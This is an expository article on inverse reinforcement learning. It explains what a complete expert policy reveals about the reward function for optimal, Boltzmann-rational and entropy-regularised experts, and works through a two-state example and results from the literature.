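# The infinite-data assumption in inverse reinforcement learning

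## Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of a fully known policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches an expert, such as a driver choosing a route or an animal in a maze, and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. An agent seeking a high total reward under this function should behave as the expert does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful when nobody knows how to write down the reward function, as with a robot that has to scramble an egg.

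Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 2000, but the problem is older. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Economists came to the same problem separately in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer people's preferences from the choices they make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

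Even 110 million trips are a finite amount of data, but much of the theory assumes unlimited demonstrations, so that the observer knows exactly how likely the expert is to take each action in each situation. Theorists then ask which reward functions could have produced that behaviour, and treat how many demonstrations an observer needs to come close to such knowledge as a separate question. No real observer has this knowledge, but theorists assume it because it isolates the uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

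### Environment, reward and policy

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) and a discount factor γ. Here T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the agent moves to state s' after taking action a in state s, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. Adding a reward function r(s,a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, turns the environment into a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. When the reward depends only on the state, it is written R(s).

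A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. The complete policy consists of the exact values of π(a|s) for every state and action. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions.

The value function v(s) is the discounted total that the expert expects from state s onwards. For an expert who acts as well as possible it satisfies the Bellman equation:

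v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · v(s') ], with the sum running over all next states s'.

The expression in square brackets is the action value Q(s,a), the total discounted reward the expert expects from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Much of the difficulty of the inverse problem arises because the expert's behaviour depends on this sum, but the observer wants to recover only the immediate reward.

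A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, whichever action it takes, so R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1. An optimal expert in B stays there forever and collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so v(B) = 2. An optimal expert in A moves immediately, so v(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

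| State and action | Next state | Reward r(s,a) | Action value Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, move | B | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 2 |
| B, move | A | 1 | 1.5 |

In the forward problem, a programmer fills in the reward column and an algorithm computes the last column. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the first two columns and the discount factor, watches the expert stay and move, and has to reconstruct the rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states, and considers the problem "inverse" because the log doesn't include rewards.

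### From demonstrations to the policy, and from the policy to the reward

The observer first estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations, which is an ordinary statistical problem, and then infers the reward from that policy, which is the inverse problem proper. Cao and colleagues explicitly separate these two steps and devote their theorems to the second.

For the first step they give an estimator that needs nothing beyond counting. After N recorded steps, the estimate of π(a|s) is

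π_N(a|s) = (number of steps at which the expert was in s and took a) ÷ (number of steps at which the expert was in s).

Suppose a demonstration in the two-state example starts in A and consists of the actions move, stay, stay, move, stay, move, stay. The expert was in A three times and moved twice, so the estimated probability of moving from A is 2/3. It was in B four times and stayed three times, so the estimated probability of staying in B is 3/4.

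Seven steps reveal little about the expert's policy. An expert who moves from A with probability 0.62 would move on exactly two of three visits about 44 per cent of the time, and one who moves with probability 0.9 would do so about 24 per cent of the time. A longer record reduces this ambiguity, because the expert draws an action independently from the same distribution π(·|A) on each visit to A. If the expert keeps returning to every state indefinitely, then by the law of large numbers the observed action frequencies in each state converge almost surely (with probability 1) to the true probabilities.

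Cao and colleagues meet that condition by studying an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises discounted reward plus λ times the randomness of its choices, measured by the entropy −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Such an expert takes every action with positive probability, so if every state can be reached from every other, each state-action pair occurs infinitely often. An estimator like the first then recovers the transition probabilities from the same record by dividing the number of times s' followed when the expert took a in s by the number of times the expert took a in s.

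After this first step, the observer knows the policy π(a|s) and the transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) for all states and actions. Cao and colleagues restate inverse reinforcement learning as the abstract question of whether the observer can then determine r, given that the expert follows the assumed rule of choice.

An observer who only wants to imitate the expert in the same environment doesn't need to recover the reward, because the complete policy is already a perfect imitation. The reward matters when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and with little variation, so past behaviour offers hardly any guidance on how people would respond to other rates. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how people would respond to a lower tax.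 Cao and colleagues also want to predict behaviour in a changed environment. They note that finding some reward function that fits the observed policy is not enough for this, and that the observer may need the one the expert actually faces. Assuming unlimited data therefore makes imitation trivial, and the problems left for theory are prediction and the study of preferences.

Assuming a fully known policy removes the problem of unvisited states and, if the expert randomises, sampling error as well. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish policy observation, where the observer receives the expert's full policy, from trajectory observation, where the observer receives only sequences of states and actions that the expert generated by following it. They remark that in many settings the first assumption is too strong and the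 second is more realistic. Their expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, so a single visit reveals the policy in that state. A trajectory therefore gives the exact policy for the states it visits but not for the others, and the observer must keep every reward function that fits at least one way of completing the policy. If the expert randomises, each visit reveals only one sampled action, so even a thousand visits to a state yield only an estimate of the policy there.

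### Identifiability and sample complexity

In the 1940s, econometricians distinguished ignorance due to limited data from ignorance that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, from the observations to their probability distribution and from that distribution to the equations that describe economic behaviour. His main example was estimating a demand curve from the price and quantity of a good. Combining the true demand and supply equations in fixed proportions produces a false demand equation that fits every data point, so further observations of price and quantity cannot reveal the error. If rainfall affects supply but not demand, however, a large enough sample that includes rainfall does determine the demand equation. Koopmans made what he called the "unrealistic assumption"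 that observations could increase indefinitely, and he called the property he was studying identifiability. He described exact knowledge of the distribution as "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, defined the study of identification as the study of what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, described the result of such analysis as an upper bound on what can be learned from finite samples.

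*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out the corresponding framework for reward functions and presents its results as "infinite-data bounds" on the information an observer can recover. Skalse and Abate (2024) develop the framework at length in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a data source as a function f that maps each possible reward function r to the data f(r) it would produce, which can be of any type. When f(r) is a policy, f is a behavioural model, the rule that determines how a reward function leads to behaviour.

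If f(r₁) = f(r₂), the reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same data, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The function f therefore groups reward functions by the data they produce, and Skalse and Abate call this grouping the invariance partition of f. A learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly may return any reward function in the same group as the true one, and they note that this mainly models how algorithms behave in the limit of infinite data. When the data are a complete policy, this group is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed behavioural model. The reward is identifiable if the complete policy and the stated assumptions determine it, usually up to an added constant.

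The two-state example shows why the reward is determined only up to a constant. If both rewards increase by 5, to R(A) = 5 and R(B) = 6, every course of action earns an extra 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. The comparison between staying and moving is unchanged, so the expert behaves identically. Any behavioural model in which the expert compares discounted totals therefore predicts the same behaviour for the reward pairs (0, 1) and (5, 6).

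Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer intends to use the reward. Skalse and Abate represent the intended use as a second function g, such as one that maps a reward to an optimal policy for some environment. If all reward functions in the feasible set give the same result under g, the observer can pick any of them without loss. Skalse and Abate also prove that anything computed from f(r) is at least as ambiguous as f(r) itself, so further processing cannot reduce the ambiguity.

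That finite demonstrations cannot do better than the complete policy follows from the probability of a record. With ρ(s₀) for the probability that the expert starts in s₀, a demonstration s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … has probability

ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The reward function enters this product only through π. Kang uses the same fact, that the distribution of what the observer sees depends only on the starting distribution, the transitions and the policy. Two reward functions that lead to the same policy give every possible record the same probability, regardless of its length.

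Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations or samples an observer needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. In the two-state example, it is how long the observer must watch to tell that the probability of moving from A is 0.62 rather than 0.9. Identifiability instead concerns what the observer could infer about R(A) and R(B) after learning that the probability is exactly 0.62.

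A negative identification result has more immediate practical consequences than a positive one. If two reward functions fit the complete policy equally well, no algorithm can distinguish them from behaviour, however large the sample. A positive result leaves open whether the observer needs a hundred demonstrations or more than anyone could collect. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most work in the field as addressing either identifiability or statistical estimation, but not both. Identifiability results mainly characterise the feasible reward set, while statistical guarantees typically don't cover the full process of estimating a policy from recorded demonstrations and then reconstructing a reward from it. The paper analyses that full process, so it has to control how errors in the estimated policy affect the reward.

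### The assumptions that come with unlimited data

The complete policy alone does not define a feasible reward set. Cao and colleagues also take as given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the weight λ that their expert puts on randomness. More data would supply only some of these.

The transition probabilities are the least troubling, since the observer can estimate them by counting transitions in the same record, at least for the actions that the expert takes. The discount factor γ is harder to determine, because Cao and colleagues' main theorem implies that a policy in which every action has positive probability is compatible with every γ in [0, 1), each with its own set of reward functions. An observer who sees only the policy in one environment must therefore get γ from another source. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in γ or in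 the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The theory also assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy that depends only on the current state, and the counting argument fails without this assumption. If an expert moves from A on odd-numbered visits and stays on even-numbered ones, the observed frequency of moving converges to 1/2, as it would for an expert who tosses a fair coin. The estimator then converges to the coin-tossing policy, which the first expert does not follow. A similar problem arises when the expert is still learning during the demonstrations, because the frequencies average over its earlier and later policies.

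Finally, the observer must know the behavioural model. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms assume that the expert is perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or entropy-regularised as described above. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Choosing a model means making an assumption about the expert's psychology that the observer may be unable to confirm from the policy alone. Kang proves this for a case in which the ambiguity is harmless. Economists usually explain apparently random choices by private shocks to the expert's preferences that the observer cannot see, whereas the entropy-regularised model assumes that the expert has a taste for randomness. With suitably matched shocks, the two models produce the same policy for any given reward function, so the observer cannot tell them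 apart from any number of demonstrations but can use either one to infer the reward. Other pairs of models link the same policy to different rewards, and choosing the wrong one can then distort the inferred reward, however many demonstrations there are.

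## A perfectly optimal expert

The oldest version of the problem concerns an expert who always takes an optimal action. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, solved it for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses by finding every performance measure under which a given control rule is optimal. Cao and colleagues credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal in a Markov decision process. Two of their three algorithms assume the observer knows the entire policy. The third uses a finite set of trajectories, which they call the more realistic case.

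### The Ng–Russell condition

Suppose that the reward R(s) depends only on the state and that the expert takes a single action π(s) in each state. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), and let P_π be the matrix whose row for s uses the expert's own action π(s). The expert receives R(s) now and the discounted value of the next state afterwards, so with R and v written as columns of numbers,

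v = R + γP_π v, and therefore v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists because γ is below 1. The expert's action in state s is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_π v for s. Taking another action a once, and then returning to the policy, is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry of P_a v for s. R(s) appears in both and cancels, so the expert's action is at least as good as a when P_π v is at least as large as P_a v in that state. Substituting the formula for v gives the Ng–Russell condition:

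(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, in every state.

The condition compares the policy only with single departures from it, but this is enough to show that the policy is optimal. If no single departure raises the expert's total in any state, then v satisfies the Bellman equation and no other policy does better. The condition therefore holds for exactly those reward functions under which the policy is optimal. The observer knows every quantity in the condition except R.

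With d states and k actions, the condition amounts to d(k − 1) linear inequalities. Each one restricts the reward functions to one side of a flat boundary. Doubling a reward function that satisfies the inequalities gives another that also satisfies them, so the remaining region is unbounded. Amin and Singh therefore also require every reward to lie between a minimum and a maximum. The result is a polytope, a bounded region with finitely many flat faces, which standard linear programming can search efficiently. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, obtain a polytope for rewards that may also depend on the action by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

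The feasible reward set always contains every constant reward function that the bounds allow. If the reward is c in every state, every state has the value c/(1 − γ) whatever the expert does. Each row of P_π and P_a sums to 1, so P_π v = P_a v, and every inequality holds with equality. A constant reward therefore fits any policy in any environment. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only these constraints may return a constant reward, even though such a reward cannot distinguish the expert's behaviour from anyone else's.

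### What the policy reveals in the two-state example

The expert in the two-state example moves from A to B and stays in B. Both rows of P_π are therefore (0, 1), since the next state is always B. With γ = 0.5, the formula for v gives

v(A) = R(A) + R(B) and v(B) = 2R(B).

In state A, the condition compares moving with staying and requires v(B) ≥ v(A). In state B, it compares staying with moving and requires the same thing. Subtracting R(B) from both sides of 2R(B) ≥ R(A) + R(B) leaves

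R(B) ≥ R(A).

This is all we can learn from the complete policy. The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, because v(B) − v(A) equals R(B) − R(A) for every γ. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the pairs (R(A), R(B)) form a square, and the feasible reward set is the half of it that forms a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true reward function (0, 1) is one corner of the triangle, and the constant rewards form the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

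A perfectly optimal expert's behaviour reveals so little about the reward function because there are only a few possible deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies but infinitely many reward functions, so many reward functions must lead to the same policy. If R(A) is fixed at 0, R(B) could rise from 0.01 to 1 without changing the expert's behaviour.

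Even the conclusion R(B) ≥ R(A) depends on the assumption that rewards belong to states. If they may also depend on the action, the same policy implies only that

r(A,stay) ≤ ½·r(A,move) + ½·r(B,stay) and r(B,move) ≤ 1½·r(B,stay) − ½·r(A,move).

A reward of 1 for moving from A, 0.5 for staying in B and 0 for everything else satisfies both inequalities. The expert then settles in B, although the largest single reward is available in A. Cao and colleagues mention a general recipe that gives a positive reward for the expert's own action in each state and zero for any other action. They allow any positive rewards, but the recipe fails if the reward for moving from A is more than three times the reward for staying in B, because the expert then does better by going back to A to collect the larger reward again.

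### One visit to each state

When the observer knows that the policy is deterministic, one visit to a state is enough to learn the expert's action there. In the example, a demonstration that starts in A and records "move" and then "stay" therefore contains the complete policy, and further steps in B would add nothing. For this expert, assuming unlimited data only means assuming coverage, which is at least one visit to every state.

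The example needs even less, because the conditions in A and B are the same inequality. Seeing the expert move from A once, or stay in B once, establishes R(B) ≥ R(A). Amin and Singh use this as a test for ranking two states, since the agent's choice in either one shows which state's reward is at least as large as the other's. In a larger environment, different states usually impose different inequalities, so the observer needs to see the expert act in more of them.

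### Ties between optimal actions

The condition contains ≥ because the expert's action may be one of several best actions. If R(A) = R(B), the expert is indifferent between staying and moving, so it may move from A and stay in B, as an expert with rewards (0, 1) would. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide reward functions into those with a unique optimal policy and those with several. In the example, only constant rewards have several optimal policies.

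An observer could rule out ties by assuming that the expert's action is strictly better than any alternative. The inequality then becomes R(B) > R(A), which excludes only the constant rewards, one edge of the triangle. Rewards such as (0.5, 0.5001) remain, and they are hardly more informative than a constant.

If the observer doesn't know that the policy is deterministic, later visits to a state can reveal a second action. A perfectly optimal expert takes only best actions, so one who sometimes stays in A and sometimes moves must value staying and moving equally. In the example, this implies R(A) = R(B). The conclusion is the same whether the expert moves with probability 0.62 or 0.9, so the frequencies add nothing to it.

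A single mistake by the expert would have the same effect. Suppose an expert with rewards (0, 1) stays in A once through inattention. An observer who assumes perfect optimality must then conclude that the reward is constant, however many times the expert moves afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) describes a similar problem in behavioural experiments, where an animal may pursue a series of subgoals and so appear inconsistent to an observer who treats its behaviour as one optimal policy. Ng and Russell's method is then likely to return zero reward everywhere.

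### Ng and Russell's rule for choosing a reward

Many applications need a single reward function, so Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing one from the feasible set. It prefers reward functions that make the expert's action much better than the next-best action, and it penalises large rewards. As Zhu and colleagues write it, apart from the symbol κ for the weight of the penalty, the rule maximises

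Σ over s of [ smallest value over a ≠ π(s) of ((P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R)(s) ] − κ · Σ over s of |R(s)|,

subject to the Ng–Russell condition and to bounds on the rewards. The term in square brackets is the gap in action value between the expert's action and the best alternative, divided by γ. The penalty tends to set rewards to zero wherever they contribute little to the gaps. A linear programme can solve the whole problem, because the smallest of several linear expressions and the absolute values can both be rewritten as linear constraints.

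In the example, the gap is R(B) − R(A) in each state, so the rule maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − κ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If κ is below 2, widening the gap adds more than the penalty subtracts, so R(B) rises to its upper bound. If κ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gain and both rewards become zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this form has such a threshold, and suggest choosing κ just below it to obtain the simplest reward function that isn't zero everywhere.

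Other researchers use different rules to choose a reward. Lazzati and Metelli use a centroid, the average point of a set of reward functions. Kim and colleagues choose a reward that maximizes the expert's advantage over a baseline policy, so the observer must assume that the baseline is bad. The table shows the results of applying Ng and Russell's rule and a simple average to the same complete policy.

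| Rule | Bounds on each reward | R(A) | R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, κ below 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ng and Russell, κ below 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ng and Russell, κ above 2 | either | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the feasible set | 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The top row matches the true reward function only by luck. If the true rewards had been (0.9, 1), the expert would have behaved identically and the rule would still have returned (0, 1). Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics". The preference for large gaps and small rewards comes from the observer, so it adds no evidence about the expert.

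The same caution applies to successful tests of the rule. Zhu and colleagues gave it the complete optimal policy for a 16-by-16 grid in which the agent could stay or move in four directions, with a 10 per cent chance of a random move. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means proportional and a random reward would score around 0. This score depends on which true reward they chose, because another with the same optimal policy would have led to the same recovered reward but a different score. The optimal policy computed from the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state under the recovered reward, so the mismatches are presumably ties between equally good actions.

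### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Some of the ambiguity in the feasible reward set could never affect an optimal agent's behaviour. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that R and αR + c are equivalent for any α > 0 and any constant c. They normalise a reward function by subtracting its smallest reward from every reward and dividing by the difference between its largest and smallest rewards, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two non-constant reward functions are equivalent exactly when their normalised forms are the same.

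An observer cannot choose between equivalent reward functions. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare the choice to one between dollars and cents. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed policy fits non-equivalent reward functions, which would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

In the two-state example, every reward function with R(B) > R(A) reduces to (0, 1), so (0.9, 1) and (5, 6) predict the same optimal behaviour as the true reward in any environment with these two states. Apart from the constant rewards, the complete policy leaves only representational unidentifiability. It therefore determines everything about the reward needed to predict a perfectly optimal expert. The size of the difference between R(A) and R(B) matters only if the expert can make mistakes.

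Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as a representational problem, because no observation can exclude it. The label fits less well here, since a constant reward isn't the true reward in different units. It permits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. Their definition of success deals with this by requiring an algorithm to identify every non-constant reward up to equivalence, while allowing any output when the true reward is constant. Requiring the algorithm to recognise indifference as well would be self-defeating, because an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with preferences, and the algorithm would then sometimes misjudge an agent that had them.

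Their example of experimental unidentifiability is a grid-world with walls, in which an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts and then stays there. It passes through a second square, y, whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent may be doing this because y carries a reward smaller than the large one at x, or only x may carry a reward and the agent may simply break ties between equally short paths in favour of y. Both explanations fit the complete policy. A penalty on reward size favours leaving y at zero, although nothing in the agent's behaviour supports this. If someone walled off x, an agent that values y would go to y, whereas one that values only x would have no reason to go anywhere. Observing the same agent in a differently walled maze can therefore reveal whether it values y.

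## An expert who chooses better actions more often

A perfectly optimal expert reveals only which action is best in each state. An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action also reveals how much better the best one is, provided that the observer knows how an action's value affects its probability. The entropy-regularised expert follows a rule of this kind, and Cao and colleagues derive the exact feasible reward set for it. This set is much smaller than the one for an optimal expert, but it still leaves one free number for each state, which is enough to make predictions about a changed environment unreliable.

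### The softmax policy

The entropy-regularised expert maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so its value function v(s) counts both. In state s it chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) · [ Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) ], with the sum running over all actions a.

Here Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · v(s'), as before. The Q term favours the best action, and the logarithm favours spreading the probability over several actions. At the best compromise, the expert gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another, which requires the expression in square brackets to be the same for every action. The average of equal numbers is that same number, and here the average is v(s). Therefore

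λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), or equivalently π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

Since the probabilities sum to 1, v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is a smooth version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The expert's rule for choosing actions is called a softmax policy. As λ approaches 0, the expert almost always chooses a best action, and as λ grows, it chooses all actions almost equally often.

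Suppose an expert with λ = 1 faces the original rewards of the two-state example, R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1. Both states offer the same two next states, so v(B) − v(A) equals the difference in immediate reward, 1. Moving from A is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more than staying, so the expert moves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62. If R(B) rose to 2, this expert would move with probability 0.73, while an optimal expert would behave as before.

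### One free number for each state

The observer can use the same equation in the other direction. Writing out Q(s,a) and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · v(s') + v(s).

The true reward function satisfies this equation when v is the expert's true value function, but the observer doesn't know that function. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the policy gives every action a positive probability, any choice of v produces exactly one reward function. An expert with that reward function has v as its value function and follows the observed policy.

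To see why, we can choose any numbers v(s), compute r from the formula, and provisionally treat v(s) as the state values. The action values are then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting them into λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So the chosen numbers satisfy the expert's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution because, as Kang shows, applying its right-hand side to two candidate solutions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. The chosen v is therefore the value function, and the softmax rule returns π.

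Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). In the two-state example there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves v(A) and v(B) free. Raising both by 10 adds 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 to every reward, which is only the harmless constant. The difference v(B) − v(A) does matter, and the policy doesn't determine it.

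Any two reward functions that fit the policy differ by Φ(s) − γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · Φ(s') for some function Φ of the state, a change known as potential shaping. At each step, shaping adds Φ(s) to the reward for the current state and subtracts γΦ(s') for the next state. One step later it adds Φ(s'), which after discounting equals the amount subtracted. Everything cancels except Φ of the starting state, which the expert cannot change.

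### Two explanations of one policy

The next example is an expert with λ = 1 who leaves A and stays in B with probability 0.8 each. The natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. The table gives two of the reward functions that fit this policy, each labeled with its assumed value of v(B).

| State and action | Probability | r₀, from v = (0, 0) | r₂, from v = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
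| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, move | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| B, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |

Under r₀, the expert likes moving when in A and staying when in B, but doesn't care which state it is in. Under r₂, it prefers being in B. Moving from A brings only 0.39 more immediate reward than staying, but being in B next adds 0.5 × 2 = 1. Under both reward functions, moving from A is worth log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more than staying in total. The policy determines this total but not how it divides into immediate reward and future value.

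Some algorithms make the division implicitly. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used family of methods, the usual model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards. Cao and colleagues compare this model with the softmax policy and find that it amounts to assuming a constant value function. The modelled expert is therefore short-sighted, and such a method would return r₀ in the example. Theorem 1 shows that this reward is consistent with the policy, but so is the reward given by any other choice of v.

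### Predictions when the actions change their effects

Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" now takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The observer wants to predict how the expert will behave once it has adjusted. An expert with r₀ cares only about the actions themselves, so it still chooses "move" in A with probability 0.80. An expert with r₂ wants to reach B, which now requires "stay", so it chooses "move" in A with probability 0.35.

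Other choices of v give other predictions. Let d be v(B) − v(A). The immediate reward for "move" in A exceeds that for "stay" by 1.39 − 0.5d. In this symmetric example, B is still worth d more than A after the swap, but "stay" now leads to B, which reduces the total advantage of "move" by another 0.5d, to 1.39 − d. The expert therefore chooses "move" with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − 1.39)). As d varies, this probability takes every value between 0 and 1, so the complete policy in the original environment does not limit how often the expert will choose "move" in A after the swap.

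This is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually enters. A reward function r(s,a) can include only the average of that term under the original transition probabilities. In the example, r₂ subtracts 1 for "move" in A because moving used to lead to B, and it still subtracts 1 when "move" no longer leads there. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that 1999-style potential shaping doesn't describe all the rewards that fit a policy in one fixed environment.

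In the original environment the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping changes the discounted total reward of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so r₀ and r₂ rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate prove this for any softmax expert of this kind, but they also show that the guarantee disappears when the environment changes. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on s and a. If the transition probabilities then change in even one state, every feasible reward set contains two reward functions as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

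This result is so strong partly because rewards can depend on the next state. A complete policy then reveals only the average reward over the next states that can follow an action. In the example, "stay" never leads from A to B before the swap, so the reward for that transition could be anything. Restricting the reward to r(s,a) removes this freedom, but the swap shows that potential shaping alone can still make a prediction useless.

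### Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts

The theorems in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* make it possible to compare what different experts reveal about the reward in the same environment. They assume that an optimal expert takes every best action with positive probability, so the observer can see which actions are tied. The results below are for rewards of the form r(s,a).

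| Expert | What the complete policy reveals | Reward functions that give the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best in each state | All that make the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | How much better one action is than another | All that differ by potential shaping |
| Entropy-regularised, λ known | How much better one action is than another | All that differ by potential shaping |

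Every reward function that fits an optimal expert has the form v(s) − γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · v(s') − g(s,a), where g is zero for the best actions and any positive number for the others. If the expert always moves from A and always stays in B, four numbers are free: v(A), v(B) and the penalties g for the two actions the expert never takes. If the expert is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and chooses between the two actions in each state with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, both penalties must be 1.39, and only v(A) and v(B) remain free.

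Random choices are therefore informative, because the expert chooses an action less often the worse it is, and its frequency measures how bad it is. The same paper finds a similar effect when people compare pairs of trajectories. If a judge errs more often when two trajectories have similar total rewards, an unlimited number of that judge's comparisons reveals more about the reward than error-free comparisons would. According to the paper, this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

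With this extra information, an observer of either noisy expert can rank all policies in the original environment, including untried ones. An optimal policy usually doesn't allow this. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some reward functions share the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts leave the same kind of ambiguity, but a Boltzmann-rational expert values the next state as if it will act optimally from then on, while an entropy-regularised expert accounts for its own future randomness. With β = λ = 1, the two models give the same feasible reward set for the example policy. If the expert stayed in B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, the two sets would have no reward function in common, so the observer must know which model applies.

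### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists derive the softmax policy from private shocks instead of a preference for randomness. In a dynamic discrete choice model, such as Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement, the expert draws a new shock for each action at every step and takes the action that maximizes Q(s,a) plus its shock.

Kang's proof that the two models are equivalent assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) shifted to have mean zero. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, so the expert prefers "move" to "stay" in A with probability 1/(1 + exp(Q(A,stay) − Q(A,move))), which is the softmax rule with λ = 1. The expected value of the best option, including shocks, is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), so the Bellman equations also match. In the example, an economist would conclude that moving from A is worth 1.39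 more than staying, before shocks are added. The expert stays when the shock for staying exceeds the shock for moving by more than 1.39, which happens one time in five.

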